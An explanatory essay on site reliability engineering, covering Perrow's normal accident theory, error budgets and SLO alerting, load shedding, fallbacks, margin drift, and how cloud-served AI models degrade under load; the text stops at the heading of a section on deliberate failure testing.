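# Site reliability engineering as a response to normal failure in large software systems

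## Normal accidents and the origins of site reliability engineering

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the practice of using engineering methods to run large software services, with an explicit allowance for failure. Google began it in 2003, and other internet companies, including Netflix and Etsy, developed related practices over the following decade. Engineers who work this way assume that some part of their service is broken at any moment. They decide how much failure users can tolerate, limit how far a fault spreads, restore service quickly and study the incident afterwards.

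Two decades earlier, the sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain technologies, such as nuclear plants and chemical works, will sooner or later have serious accidents however hard people work to prevent them. He concluded that society should give some of them up. Internet companies accepted much the same premise about their own systems but kept building them. Their experience is the longest trial so far of running complex software on that premise, although website failures rarely kill anyone.

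### Perrow's argument

Perrow gives the shortest version of the argument in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. Any part of a system can fail, including its procedures, operators and surroundings as well as its equipment. Designers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms, which cope with most single failures. Occasionally, though, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way nobody anticipated. Perrow calls the underlying property interactive complexity, meaning that the parts of the system can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. Shared components, feedback loops and instruments that show the state of the plant only indirectly all increase it. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow adds that operators often cannot understand such a combination for some critical period, either because they cannot see it or because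 they see it and do not believe it.

That confusion does more harm in a tightly coupled system, where disturbances spread quickly and leave little slack or time to intervene. Operators cannot pause or reorder the steps of the process, and they can replace a failed part only with a substitute that designers provided in advance. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so the cause of a break is easy to understand, but understanding it does not help once the dam has broken. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, which is why Perrow worried about them most.

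Adding another safety device, the natural response, also adds a part that can fail and can interact with everything near it. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) retells the case as support for Perrow on this point, but rejects his larger conclusion.

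*Normal Accidents* opens with the example of a person who misses a job interview. The person cracks the coffee pot, then leaves the car keys locked inside. The neighbor's car has a dead generator, and the buses are on strike. Each failure is trivial and had a backup, but together they make the person miss the interview. Perrow calls this a system accident, or normal accident, because the failures interacted in a way nobody had planned for. If the person's own car had failed to start and there had been no other way to travel, it would have been a component failure accident, in which a part breaks and the expected consequence follows. The distinction depends on whether the designers anticipated how the failures would interact, not on the size of the loss.

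The accident that prompted the theory, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, followed the same pattern. Four things failed, three of which had failed before and the fourth of which was a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but together they produced correct yet misleading instrument readings. Following their training, the operators made matters worse, and over half the core melted.

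"Normal" in this theory describes a property of the system, not how often accidents happen. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," Perrow writes. He applies the label sparingly. He considers Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle and the Exxon Valdez avoidable accidents in which people made large mistakes. In his view, ordinary prevention could address most disasters, and only the remaining few are normal accidents. Where those could kill hundreds of people at once, he thinks society should abandon the technology, shrink it or redesign it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

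Researchers who studied high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, answered that some organizations run hazardous, complex systems for long periods with very few accidents. They credited training, learning from experience, backups and a commitment to safety at every level.

Dulac and colleagues object that the examples do not fit the claim. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers decoupled it by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart.

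The same paper also argues that Perrow is too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only safety measure he considers seriously. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling, and they can limit harm without predicting its cause. A shipbuilder provides lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink. Perrow concedes part of this, since he thinks most systems that began as complex and tightly coupled found ways to become less so. Surfing Complexity's *Normal incidents* (2023) reports that other theories have since displaced Perrow's in safety science, but still finds the idea of a normal incident useful. Limiting harm without knowing its cause matters most in software, where engineers can often restore an earlier version before they know what is wrong with the current one.

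### Why something in a large service is always broken

A large online service runs on thousands of ordinary computers, or servers, in several data centers. Its engineers divide the work among many programs, called services. One checks passwords, another stores photographs, and another ranks search results. Each runs as many identical copies, and a single click may call on dozens of services. Researchers at Tufts University's DOCC Lab counted more than 18,500 services and 12 million running copies at Meta, and found that the arrangement changed constantly.

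At that scale, rare faults become routine. Suppose each server works 99.9% of the time and servers fail independently. In a group of 10,000, an average of ten are down at any moment, and the chance that all of them are up is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Slashdot's *A Look At the Workings of Google's Data Centers* reports, citing Google's Jeff Dean, that a new cluster of machines typically has 1,000 individual machine failures in its first year, nearly three a day. *Characterizing Cloud Computing Hardware Reliability*, by Vishwanath and Nagappan, also describes hardware failure as the norm at this scale.

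Dean's list also includes failures that the simple arithmetic misses, because servers share power and cooling. In that first year, one power unit fails and shuts down 500 to 1,000 machines for about six hours. The cluster also has a roughly even chance of overheating and losing most of its servers within five minutes. Spare copies protect a service only if they do not depend on the same power, network or software as the copies they replace.

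Software can also fail without any component breaking. A 2016 Reddit outage, which Nolan (2020) cites in *Constraints and Controls*, is an example of interactive complexity in Perrow's sense. Engineers switched off an automatic scaling program for maintenance, and a second program, working as intended, switched it back on.

Coupling is harder to judge because a request can usually wait a moment or go to another server, which is loose coupling by Perrow's criteria, but a faulty change can reach every server within minutes. Perrow listed software failures among the newer risks, but he found the year 2000 date problem reassuring because many small systems failed and the failures stayed isolated. He noted that extensive repairs beforehand had helped.

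### How Google, Netflix and Etsy came to plan for failure

Before SRE, companies usually split the work between developers, who wrote software, and system administrators, who kept it running. Developers wanted to release new features, and administrators wanted nothing to change while they were on call. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of Google's book on SRE, Ben Treynor Sloss writes that administrators added launch reviews, and developers avoided them by calling their launches "flag flips" or "incremental updates". Manual work also grew with traffic, so a successful product needed more and more administrators.

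Treynor Sloss joined Google in 2003 to run a production team of seven. He had only worked as a software engineer, and he organized the group as a software engineering team. Its members would write programs to do the repetitive work, and Google later capped their operational duties at half their time to leave room for this. He does not credit accident theory for any of these choices. The connection to Perrow comes from Google's second book on SRE. Its chapter *How SRE Relates to DevOps* compares SRE with DevOps, a looser movement to bring developers and administrators together, and a footnote under the heading "Accidents Are Normal" cites the Wikipedia article on Perrow's book. The chapter concludes that companies gain more from speeding recovery than from preventing accidents. Perrow did not draw this conclusion, which holds only where recovery is possible.

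Treynor Sloss attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, a figure based on Google's experience for which he gives no breakdown. Engineers therefore use two techniques to limit the harm from changes. A canary release applies a change to a small share of traffic first, while engineers watch for problems. A rollback returns software, configuration or a model to an earlier version. If a canary receives 1% of traffic, a bad change affects about 1% of requests until the rollback finishes.

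Etsy, an online marketplace, began releasing smaller software changes more often. McKinley, an engineer who joined in 2007, remembers an employee typing commands by hand to release weeks of other people's work, often with bad results. Etsy's *Quantum of Deployment* describes the replacement, a web page with a button. A release had taken three developers, an operations engineer and over an hour; it now took one person under two minutes. By 2014 the company was releasing more than 50 times a day, according to InfoQ's *How Etsy Deploys More Than 50 Times a Day* (2014). When a small change causes trouble, engineers have little code to check and little to undo. However, the button can spread a mistake just as fast, and Etsy's account reports the speed of releases but not the number of outages before and after the switch.

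Netflix faced this problem when it moved its service onto computers rented from Amazon, whose failures it could not control. Its engineers built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down working servers at random. *The Best Way to Avoid Failure Is to Fail Constantly* (2010) quotes an early explanation from Netflix's John Ciancutti that a system that does not constantly practice surviving failure will probably not survive an unexpected one. Netflix (2011) compared these deliberate shutdowns to puncturing a tire in the driveway every Sunday to check whether the spare is inflated and the driver remembers how to fit it. Chaos Monkey ran during business hours, with engineers standing by.

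### Why the target is below 100%

Netflix's engineers reasoned that no single component can guarantee 100% uptime, so the whole system has to survive the loss of any part. Google argues that past a certain point, users gain nothing from more reliability, because their phones, home networks and internet providers fail too. This argument would hold even if perfect reliability were possible. Google's *Embracing Risk* puts the typical error rate of internet providers between 0.01% and 1%.

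A user whose connection loses 0.1% of requests sees 1,000 failures in a million requests, before counting any caused by the service. A service that succeeds 99.99% of the time adds about 100 failures, and one that succeeds 99.999% of the time adds about 10. The user cannot tell 1,100 failures from 1,010. This argument against extra reliability is weaker for users on the best connections, which lose only 100 requests in a million, because their totals are 200 and 110. Google weighs the small gain against the cost, since a further step in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before and takes engineers away from building features. Google therefore sets a target below 100% and lets developers spend the remainder, called the error budget, on releases.

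All of this assumes that a failure is an unanswered request. Google treats other failures differently. If a contacts application fails to show some profile pictures, engineers fix it while the service runs. If it shows one user's private contacts to another, *Embracing Risk* considers it appropriate to take the whole service down. Treynor Sloss exempts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from his rule against 100% targets, and the *Preface* to Google's first book leaves out software for nuclear plants, aircraft and medical equipment. The *Preface* calls it unsurprising that SRE arose in web services, where a company can change the software on its own servers with comparatively little disruption.

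Cloud-served AI is an AI model that runs on its provider's computers and reaches users over the internet, so the provider can monitor, change or stop it. Its infrastructure closely resembles that of the services Google and Etsy run, with similar servers, shared dependencies and frequent releases. A provider can try a new model on a small share of traffic and roll it back, which it cannot do with copies that users have downloaded. But a model can also fail by promptly giving a wrong answer, or by taking an action that a rollback cannot undo. Which properties of web services made their failures tolerable, and does cloud-served AI share them?

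## Setting service levels and error budgets

A reliability target below 100% is of little use until a company decides what counts as a failure, how many failures it will accept and what its engineers will do when failures reach that number. Google's *Implementing SLOs* gives a procedure for making these decisions, using an invented mobile phone game as the example.

### Choosing an indicator and an objective

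Engineers first choose a service level indicator (SLI), a measure of how good the service is. Google recommends a ratio of good events to all events. For the game, one indicator is the share of requests that the server answers without an error code, and another is the share it answers within 450 milliseconds. Correctness is harder to measure, both for a game's league table and for an AI answer, because someone has to know the right output. The game's engineers keep a set of hand-checked records and compare the program's results with them.

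Where engineers measure a service also affects which failures they detect. A server's own log omits requests that never reached the server. A test program that visits the site from outside can detect those failures, but it can miss a fault that affects only some users. Code in the user's browser comes closest to measuring what the user sees, but engineers have to build and maintain a system to collect its reports.

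The team then sets a service level objective (SLO), the target for an indicator over a period. In four weeks the game received 3,663,253 requests and answered 97.123% of them successfully, so its engineers round down and start with a target of 97%. That leaves an error budget of 3% of requests, or 109,897 failures. The 105,388 requests that failed in those four weeks would have used 96% of this budget.

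A target copied from past performance may be stricter or looser than users need, so Google advises teams to check it against complaints. In its example, a service lost 10% of its error budget on a day with five support tickets and lost none on a day with 40. The 40 tickets suggest that users had a problem the indicator missed.

The right target also depends on the business. For a typical office software service, Google might promise customers 99.9% availability per quarter, with contractual penalties, and set itself a stricter internal target. When it bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower target because the site was changing quickly and new features mattered more.

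When failures reduce revenue, a company can calculate whether a higher availability target is worth the cost. Google gives the example of a service that earns $1 million from requests of equal value. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would prevent 0.09% of requests from failing. Those requests are worth $900, so the improvement makes sense only if it costs less than that. Going from 99.99% to 99.999% would be worth another $90. The calculation doesn't account for customers who leave for good after a bad outage, and it counts revenue from people who try again as lost.

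A team can state the budget in time or in requests. A 99.99% target allows 52.56 minutes of downtime a year, or 250 errors in 2.5 million requests. Google usually counts requests, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working. It also prefers a rolling four-week period to a calendar month, since users still remember a recent outage when a new month begins.

### Adding up dependencies

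Most services depend on other services, whose failures also use up the error budget. Suppose a request must pass through five services that fail independently, each available 99.99% of the time. All five work with probability 0.9999^5, or about 99.95%. Expected downtime is then about 4.4 hours a year, compared with 53 minutes for a single service.

This sum overstates downtime when services share a dependency. Suppose half of each service's downtime comes from one login system that all five use. When the login system fails, all five fail together, so its downtime should be counted once instead of five times. Total downtime is 0.005% for the login system plus five times 0.005% for everything else. That is 0.03%, which leaves 99.97% availability.

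The assumption of independence, which was too pessimistic here, is too optimistic for spare copies of a service. Two copies, each available 99.9% of the time, would both be down only 0.0001% of the time if they failed independently. If half of each copy's downtime has a shared cause, both are down about 0.05% of the time, or 500 times as long. Google calls such calculations "deceptive" unless engineers have accounted for every dependency the copies share.

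*The Calculus of Service Availability* (2017), by Treynor Sloss and three colleagues, counts each shared dependency once and advises that it should be about ten times as reliable as the service that needs it. In the paper's example, a 99.99% service can be down for 53 minutes a year, and five independent dependencies at 99.999% account for 26 of those minutes. The other 27 have to cover the service's own outages. The example assumes one full outage and three that each affect a fifth of the service, which together equal 1.6 full outages, so each full outage can last 17 minutes. Detecting the problem takes two minutes and getting an engineer to start work takes five, which leaves ten minutes to stop the harm. A team that cannot work that fast has to make its outages rarer or smaller.

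### Alerting on the speed of spending

Engineers want a warning while most of the budget is left, but alerting on every brief rise in errors can produce too many alerts. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* calculates that sending an alert whenever the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1% could produce 144 alerts a day for a service that has a 99.9% target and still meets it.

Google uses the burn rate, which is how fast a service is using its error budget divided by the speed that would use it up exactly at the end of the period. A 99.9% target over 30 days allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage. With that target, a steady error rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1, and an error rate of 1.44% is a burn rate of 14.4. One hour is 1/720 of 30 days, so an hour at a burn rate of 14.4 uses 14.4/720, or 2%, of the budget. At that speed the whole budget would last 50 hours.

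Google suggests these starting values for a 99.9% target:

| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used over the long window | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Call an engineer now |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Call an engineer now |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | Open a ticket for working hours |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Open a ticket for working hours |

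An alert goes out only when the average burn rate exceeds the threshold in both windows. The long window filters out brief error spikes, and the short one makes the alert stop soon after the errors do. In a complete outage, the first alert goes out after about 52 seconds.

The method works badly for services with little traffic. At ten requests an hour, a 99.9% target allows seven failures in 30 days, and a single failure uses 13.9% of the budget and pages an engineer. The method also works badly for very strict targets. A complete outage uses up a monthly budget of 0.001% in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems take their next measurement. Engineers can meet such a target only by making complete outages very unlikely, for example by releasing each change to 1% of users first. The same fault then takes 43 minutes to use up the budget.

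### Settling the dispute between change and stability

Companies reward developers for releasing quickly and operators for keeping the service up, so the two groups disagree about how much testing is enough and how long to watch a canary release. Google observes that without an agreed numerical reliability target, the outcome may depend on who negotiates better.

Product managers set the target, a monitoring system measures the result, and developers may release changes as long as some of the error budget remains. If a service has a 99.999% target, a fault that causes 0.0002% of a quarter's requests to fail uses 20% of the budget. Developers who skip tests put their own next launch at risk, so they have a reason to be careful. Operators have less reason to block a risky release when most of the budget is unused. Google adds that this works only if its reliability engineers have the authority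 to stop launches.

The parties therefore agree in writing, before any outage, on what will happen when the budget runs out. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is such an agreement for the game. If the service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all releases except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs. The team must also work on reliability if its own code or procedures caused the overrun, but it may continue developing features if the cause was a company-wide network failure. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a postmortem, and the chief technology officer settles disagreements.

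A freeze can itself lead to failures, because the team loses the advantage of releasing small changes. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing code during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up, and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows.

Alex Hidalgo, a former Google engineer who helped write its books on SRE, now thinks the books put too much weight on freezes. In *The One With SLOs*, a Google podcast episode, he says one of their biggest mistakes was the rule that teams should ship features while error budget remains and otherwise work on reliability. He says the rule suited most teams at Google, but teams elsewhere may run software they do not own and cannot freeze. He has found budgets most useful in weekly reviews, where they show which services need a closer look. Hidalgo works for a company that sells SLO software, so he has an interest in teams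 continuing to use SLOs.

An error budget moves the dispute between developers and operators to the choice of target. Google allows a team that has trouble launching features to loosen its objective, which enlarges the budget. Google also warns, in its comparison of SRE with DevOps, that people will game any numeric measure, sometimes with good intentions. Arguing about the target is still an improvement if the two sides settle it before an outage.

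### Evidence that budgets improve reliability

The main evidence comes from a survey by DORA, a Google research project on how teams build and run software. DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* compares how many reliability practices teams had adopted with how well they met their reliability targets. It found no relationship among teams with few of the practices, but past a certain level of adoption, more practices strongly predicted better reliability. Stanke (2023), in *Reliability and SRE in the 2022 State of DevOps Report*, goes further and says teams that have adopted few practices should expect their reliability to get worse at first.

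This is weak support for error budgets. The analysis compares teams at different levels of adoption, so it cannot show what happened to any one team as it adopted more. It groups SRE practices together and does not separate out the effect of error budgets. Respondents rated their own success at meeting their targets, and a team can improve that rating by choosing an easier target. DORA also found that teams with a trusting, cooperative culture were more likely both to practice SRE and to have reliable services, so culture may explain part of the result.

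Other evidence is weaker. McCoy and Forsgren (2020), in *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, report that 46% of the organizations they surveyed used SLOs. Of those, 40% had done so for a year or less, and half rarely or never revised their targets. They cite case studies of two companies, Schlumberger and Evernote, as evidence of the benefits. *The Calculus of Service Availability* credits Google's practices for services that consistently exceed 99.99% availability, but has no comparison group. A better test would compare similar teams with and without error budgets, using a measure of reliability that the teams did not set themselves.

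### Failures that are not interchangeable

Even if error budgets reduce the number of failures, they count every failure the same. Google concedes in a footnote that users would probably prefer one four-hour outage a month to four one-hour outages, and either of those to a constant error rate of 0.5%, although the budget treats all three alike.

In the game example, a bad release causes 14,066 errors, or 13% of the budget, and happens two or three times a year. The loss of the game's only database server causes about 72,000 errors, or 65%, but happens once in five years. On average, bad releases use at least twice as much budget as database losses, so Google advises the team to fix releases first. That is sensible if engineers can restore the database from backups in 20 hours, as the example assumes. If the backups turned out to be unreadable, the players would lose everything, and the earlier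 error counts would not have warned the team.

Suppose two services each fail 1,000 of a million requests a month, so both just meet a 99.9% target. The first service's failures are all harmless. The second has a 1 in 120 chance each month that one failure will cost $120 million. Its expected loss is $1 million a month, but there is about a 90% chance that a year passes without the disaster and the two services' records look the same. Even when the disaster happens, it adds at most one failure to the count. The expected loss also understates the problem if the company cannot survive losing $120 million at once.

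Google, for example, contrasts missing profile pictures with private contacts shown to a stranger. The phone game's availability indicator counts a request as failed only if the server returns an error code, so it would count a page showing someone else's contacts as a success. Google considers it appropriate to take the service down in that case, but doing so produces thousands of failures and may exhaust the error budget. Engineers can write a separate indicator for privacy leaks, but they have to anticipate the leak, and a 0.1% allowance for it would make no sense. Google has since said that some losses have a budget of zero.

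A service-wide total can also hide failures concentrated on a few customers. If 1,000 customers send equal traffic and every request from one of them fails, the service still scores 99.9%. Narayan Desai, who was responsible for the reliability of Google's data analytics products, describes the experience with SLOs in Google's cloud business as decidedly mixed. Businesses there build on Google's computers, and he says in Google's *Rethinking SLOs* that "no one wants to be in the error budget." Narrower objectives help, but one internal service had about a quarter of a million of them. With that many, Desai says, a service is always missing some target, and engineers struggle to tell which misses matter.

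### What other industries do

Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries* draws on interviews with a dozen of the company's engineers about their earlier careers in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and medicine. The group is small, and all of them had left those fields for Google, but they describe a very different attitude to change in their old fields.

Dan Sheridan, a former safety consultant to the British nuclear industry, recalls the principle that if something works, nobody should change it. Jeff Stevenson was a nuclear engineer on a US Navy submarine, where opening a valve required an operator, a supervisor and a third crew member on the phone to the engineering watch officer. The Navy distrusted automation partly because a computer could make a large, irreversible mistake very quickly. Matthew Toia, who worked on air traffic control software, says that in aviation, computers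 can switch to backup systems on their own, but people trust automation in certain other tasks only after someone has verified it.

Some failures can be eliminated instead of budgeted for. Erik Gross designed software for laser eye surgery, where a doctor originally typed in the patient's measurements and could confuse the left eye with the right. Engineers first added a check for implausible numbers. Later machines photographed the iris at the examination and matched it again before surgery, which eliminated that class of errors.

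The nearest equivalent to a launch freeze comes from finance. John Li's former trading company had an enforcement team, separate from the traders, that shut the system down at the first abnormality instead of waiting for an allowance of losses to run out. Only that team could restart it. The industry had reason for caution. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in a few hours.

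Google concludes that it can use error budgets because most of its services operate where "lives are not directly at risk." Whether lives are at risk depends on what people use a service for, and this can vary within the same system. In telecommunications, where two of the interviewees had worked, an outage may only annoy callers, or someone may die because they cannot reach emergency services.

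## Running a service while parts of it are broken

An error budget allows some failures, but engineers still have to keep one broken part from stopping everything else. Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, wrote an influential account of how systems do this, *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He was writing about patient safety, but engineers of large websites took up the paper a decade later.

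### From hospitals to websites

Cook argues that a complex system always contains many small faults. None can cause a disaster alone, so staff treat them as minor. Removing them all would cost too much, and it is hard to predict which will matter. The faults also keep changing as people bring in new equipment, reorganize their work and repair earlier problems. A complex system therefore operates in degraded mode, with some parts broken or some functions reduced.

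Backups stop many faults from spreading, and people make up for much of the rest. People move resources to where they expect demand, shield vulnerable parts, prepare ways to retreat, and cut back work at early signs of trouble. Perrow stressed that operators often cannot understand an accident in time, while Cook emphasizes that their everyday adjustments prevent most accidents. Cook's essay lists 18 short observations without data, so it offers a way of looking at failures more than evidence about them.

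In *How Complex Systems Fail: A WebOps Perspective* (2009), John Allspaw, an operations engineer who later worked at Etsy, recommended the essay to everyone in his industry, though he wasn't sure Cook had ever thought of websites. A handbook for web engineers reprinted it the next year, with an introduction in which Allspaw (2010) recalled that he was at first convinced Cook had written it for web engineers. In *The Operations Gradient*, Brooker (2014), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), drew on a lecture by Cook to ask whether listening more to operators would make complex systems safer.

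Allspaw also turned Cook's description of what staff do in the moment into design advice, telling engineers to let their fear of outages guide their architecture and code. A website can fail faster than anyone can react, so engineers write many of the adjustments into software in advance. A nurse who runs out of beds can improvise, but a program applies only the rules engineers wrote for situations they foresaw. Like Perrow, Cook warned that added safeguards can create new ways to fail, and software that handles faults carries the same risk.

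### Keeping a damaged service running

The simplest protection is redundancy, or spare capacity. AWS groups its data centers into zones that do not share power. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* recommends that a service spread over three zones should have 50% more capacity than it needs. If the service receives 1,000 requests a second, each zone should be able to handle 500, though it normally handles about 333. When one zone fails, the other two take 500 each, and nobody has to start a new server.

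Starting servers in an emergency is risky because it depends on the control plane, the software that adds, removes and reconfigures machines. The control plane has more parts than the software that provides the service, so it breaks more often. AWS therefore stores the routing information each physical machine needs on that machine. If the control plane fails, existing servers keep exchanging traffic, although new servers and new security rules may be delayed.

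A service can also keep using old data when it cannot get new data. Cloudflare, whose network relays traffic for many websites, was not prepared to do this in November 2025. An automatic update gave its bot detection system a faulty file, which crashed the software that read it, and the network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concludes that safe default settings would have let the traffic through. By May 2026, Cloudflare had changed its systems to reject an unreadable file and keep the last one that worked. Old data does little harm in a list of film recommendations, but an old list of permissions may admit an employee whom the company has since dismissed.

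A circuit breaker protects a service from a dependency that has become slow or faulty. It normally lets requests through, but if failures or delays cross a threshold, it blocks them so the service does not tie up resources waiting for replies. After a pause it lets a few through as a test and resumes normal traffic if they succeed. Michael Haken of AWS describes how a breaker can enlarge a fault. If a database has trouble only with records from A to H, a single breaker for the whole database also blocks requests for I to Z. AWS uses smaller breakers for separate parts, which are harder to build and tune.

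Engineers can also divide a service into cells, independent copies that each serve a different group of customers. Cloudflare has done this with Workers, its product for running customers' programs, and it sends changes to the cell for free customers first. Isolation works only if requests stay inside their cell. Suppose one of three AWS zones is faulty and a request passes through five services, with a zone chosen at random for each. The request has a (2/3)^5, or 13%, chance of avoiding the faulty zone. If it stays in the zone where it started, the chance is 67%.

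### Choosing which requests to drop

When demand exceeds capacity, some requests have to go unanswered. Suppose an online shop can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,500. If it accepts them all in order of arrival, the queue grows by 500 every second. After four seconds, 2,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait two seconds. If customers' browsers give up after two seconds, the shop's servers soon spend all their time on answers that nobody will receive, and its goodput falls to zero. Yanacek uses that word in *Using load shedding to avoid overload* for requests answered correctly and soon enough to be useful.

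When requests fail, browsers and other programs try again. If 1,500 requests arrive each second and each gets up to three attempts, traffic can approach 4,500 requests a second. Google's *Handling Overload* describes a rule that limits retries to 10% of each client's requests. That would hold the total to about 1,650. Without such a limit, retries can keep an overload going after the original surge has passed.

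Load shedding means refusing some requests on purpose so that the rest can succeed. The shop has to refuse 500 a second, and the result depends on which ones it picks:

| Type of request | Arriving per second | Answered with random shedding | Answered with shedding by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Product pages for shoppers | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Recommendations | 400 | 267 | 100 |
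| Search engine crawlers | 200 | 133 | 0 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Random shedding is worse than it looks in the table. If a purchase takes three successive requests, each with a two-thirds chance of success, about 30% of purchases go through on the first try. Yanacek therefore advises servers to favor requests that finish a task over requests that start one. Under an availability objective that counts all requests equally, either method would produce 500 failures a second.

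To shed load by importance, a server has to know how important a request is before doing much work on it. Google labels each request with one of four levels of importance and by default copies the label to any further requests that the original triggers. Overloaded servers refuse requests at the lowest level first.

Refusing a request also takes work. If it takes a tenth of the work of answering one, the shop can answer 944 requests a second, which is still enough for every payment and product page. If it takes half the work, the shop can answer only 500, and two-thirds of the product pages fail. Google reduces this work by having the calling programs hold back requests once servers have refused about half of their recent ones. This is less effective for programs that send requests only occasionally, because they have too little recent information about the state of the server.

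Netflix has tested shedding requests by importance on its playback service. Half of that service's requests are prefetches, which load data for a title before the viewer presses play. A failed prefetch only makes the title start slightly later. In *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix*, Mendiratta and Fedorka describe an experiment that sent a server more traffic than it could handle. Both kinds of request failed at the same rate when the server treated them equally, but giving priority to viewers pressing play let all of their requests succeed while many prefetches failed. The method helped less during a popular live event, when the surge consisted of critical requests and Netflix could not answer them all. Mendiratta and Fedorka do not report whether Netflix has had fewer or shorter outages since adopting it.

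### Backup plans that make an outage worse

Engineers at Amazon distrust fallbacks, a common way of handling a fault by using a different method to get the same result. Jacob Gabrielson explains why in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019). Around 2001, Amazon's website began showing shipping speeds beside its products. Each web server kept the data in a cache, a fast local copy, and queried the main database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. This took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide, because they used the same database. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have left the shipping speeds off the website.

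Gabrielson argues that such failures are typical. A fallback runs so rarely that its bugs can stay hidden for years, and a realistic test would need many machines to fail together. Amazon prefers to make the main method more reliable, or to use both the main method and the fallback all the time so that engineers find out early if one has stopped working. Google applies a similar idea to load shedding by regularly running a few servers close to overload.

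Gabrielson's objection applies most to fallbacks that add work during an emergency. If a cache normally answers 90% of reads, losing it sends the database ten times its usual traffic. Dropping requests (load shedding) or leaving out recommendations is safer because it reduces the work, but it can still go wrong. During one YouTube outage, Google engineers tried a risky form of load shedding and caused a cascading failure, in which overload spreads from one group of servers to the next.

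### Drift and hidden loss of margin

A service that copes well with faults gives its owners less reason to repair them. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the resulting danger in 1997. Managers try to avoid losing money and workers try to avoid overwork. Both pressures push operations towards a boundary beyond which accidents happen, and nobody knows exactly where it lies. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applies the idea to hospitals. Hospitals once had enough slack that trouble in one department had little effect on others. As managers removed spare capacity to save money, the departments became tightly coupled, and a shortage of beds in one could delay surgery in another.

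In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people get used to such danger. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. As the shuttle kept returning safely, engineers and managers came to see the damage as an acceptable risk, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. In 1986 a seal failed and the seven people aboard Challenger died.

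Site reliability engineers can reply that an error budget sets in advance how much failure is tolerated, so a team can't quietly accept a little more each month. But the budget limits only the failures it counts. Suppose traffic to the three-zone service grows from 1,000 to 1,200 requests a second. Together the zones can handle 1,500, so every request succeeds and the public status page stays green. But any two zones can handle only 1,000, so the service can no longer survive the loss of one. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a group of servers that receives 1,200 requests a second instead of 1,000 after another group fails. The servers begin to crash, and the group ends up answering far fewer than 1,000.

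Load shedding can hide the problem further. Refusing a request is quick, so if a server refuses 60% of its traffic, the median response time may look excellent while the remaining users wait. Refusals also keep processor use down, and many companies rely on that measure to decide when to add servers. In an example from Mendiratta and Fedorka, a service adds servers at 50% processor use, begins refusing unimportant requests at 60%, and refuses critical ones only at 80%. If it began refusing requests at 50% too, the extra servers might never start.

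Engineers can instead measure the margin by increasing traffic until the service begins to fail. In one example from Netflix, a group of servers normally receives 100 requests a second. It can answer up to 130, and can refuse another 120 before the number it answers starts to fall. If normal traffic grew to 120, the spare capacity for answering requests would shrink from 30% to 8% without users noticing. A company that tracks its spare capacity can act before an outage, provided its managers will pay for servers that seem idle.

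### When an AI model gives degraded answers

When a provider of cloud-served AI runs short of computing power, it can reduce the work each request takes by sending requests to a smaller model, shortening the reasoning a model writes before answering, or switching off tools such as web search. Engineers call this graceful degradation, and Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* allows for reduced accuracy. A search engine under heavy load can likewise look through only part of its index.

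Users may not notice that the answers have become worse. Suppose the usual model answers 95% of questions correctly and the smaller one 90%. Over 20 questions, a user can expect one wrong answer from the usual model and two from the smaller one. Even a user who recognizes every mistake has a 39% chance of seeing at most one from the smaller model. Many users ask because they do not know the answer, so they will miss some mistakes. The smaller model may also respond faster, which would improve the provider's speed indicator even though the answers are worse.

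The loss is larger when a model works through a long task by itself. If a task has 20 steps and every step has to succeed, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes 82% of tasks, and one that gets 97% right finishes 54%. Users would probably notice more failures, but they could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or the tasks had become harder.

A provider can deal with part of this by stating which model produced each answer and letting customers refuse a substitute. A student may prefer a weaker answer to none, while a hospital that uses a model to check drug doses may prefer an error message. Cloudflare now makes this kind of choice for each component that handles traffic. If neither the new nor the old settings are available for its bot detector, which is a machine learning model, Cloudflare lets traffic through. Visitors to its customers' websites see nothing wrong,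 but some bots may get in. The choice is harder for an AI provider if the program that screens its model's answers for dangerous content breaks down, because keeping the service available would mean sending out unscreened answers.

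## Causing failures on purpose to test a system

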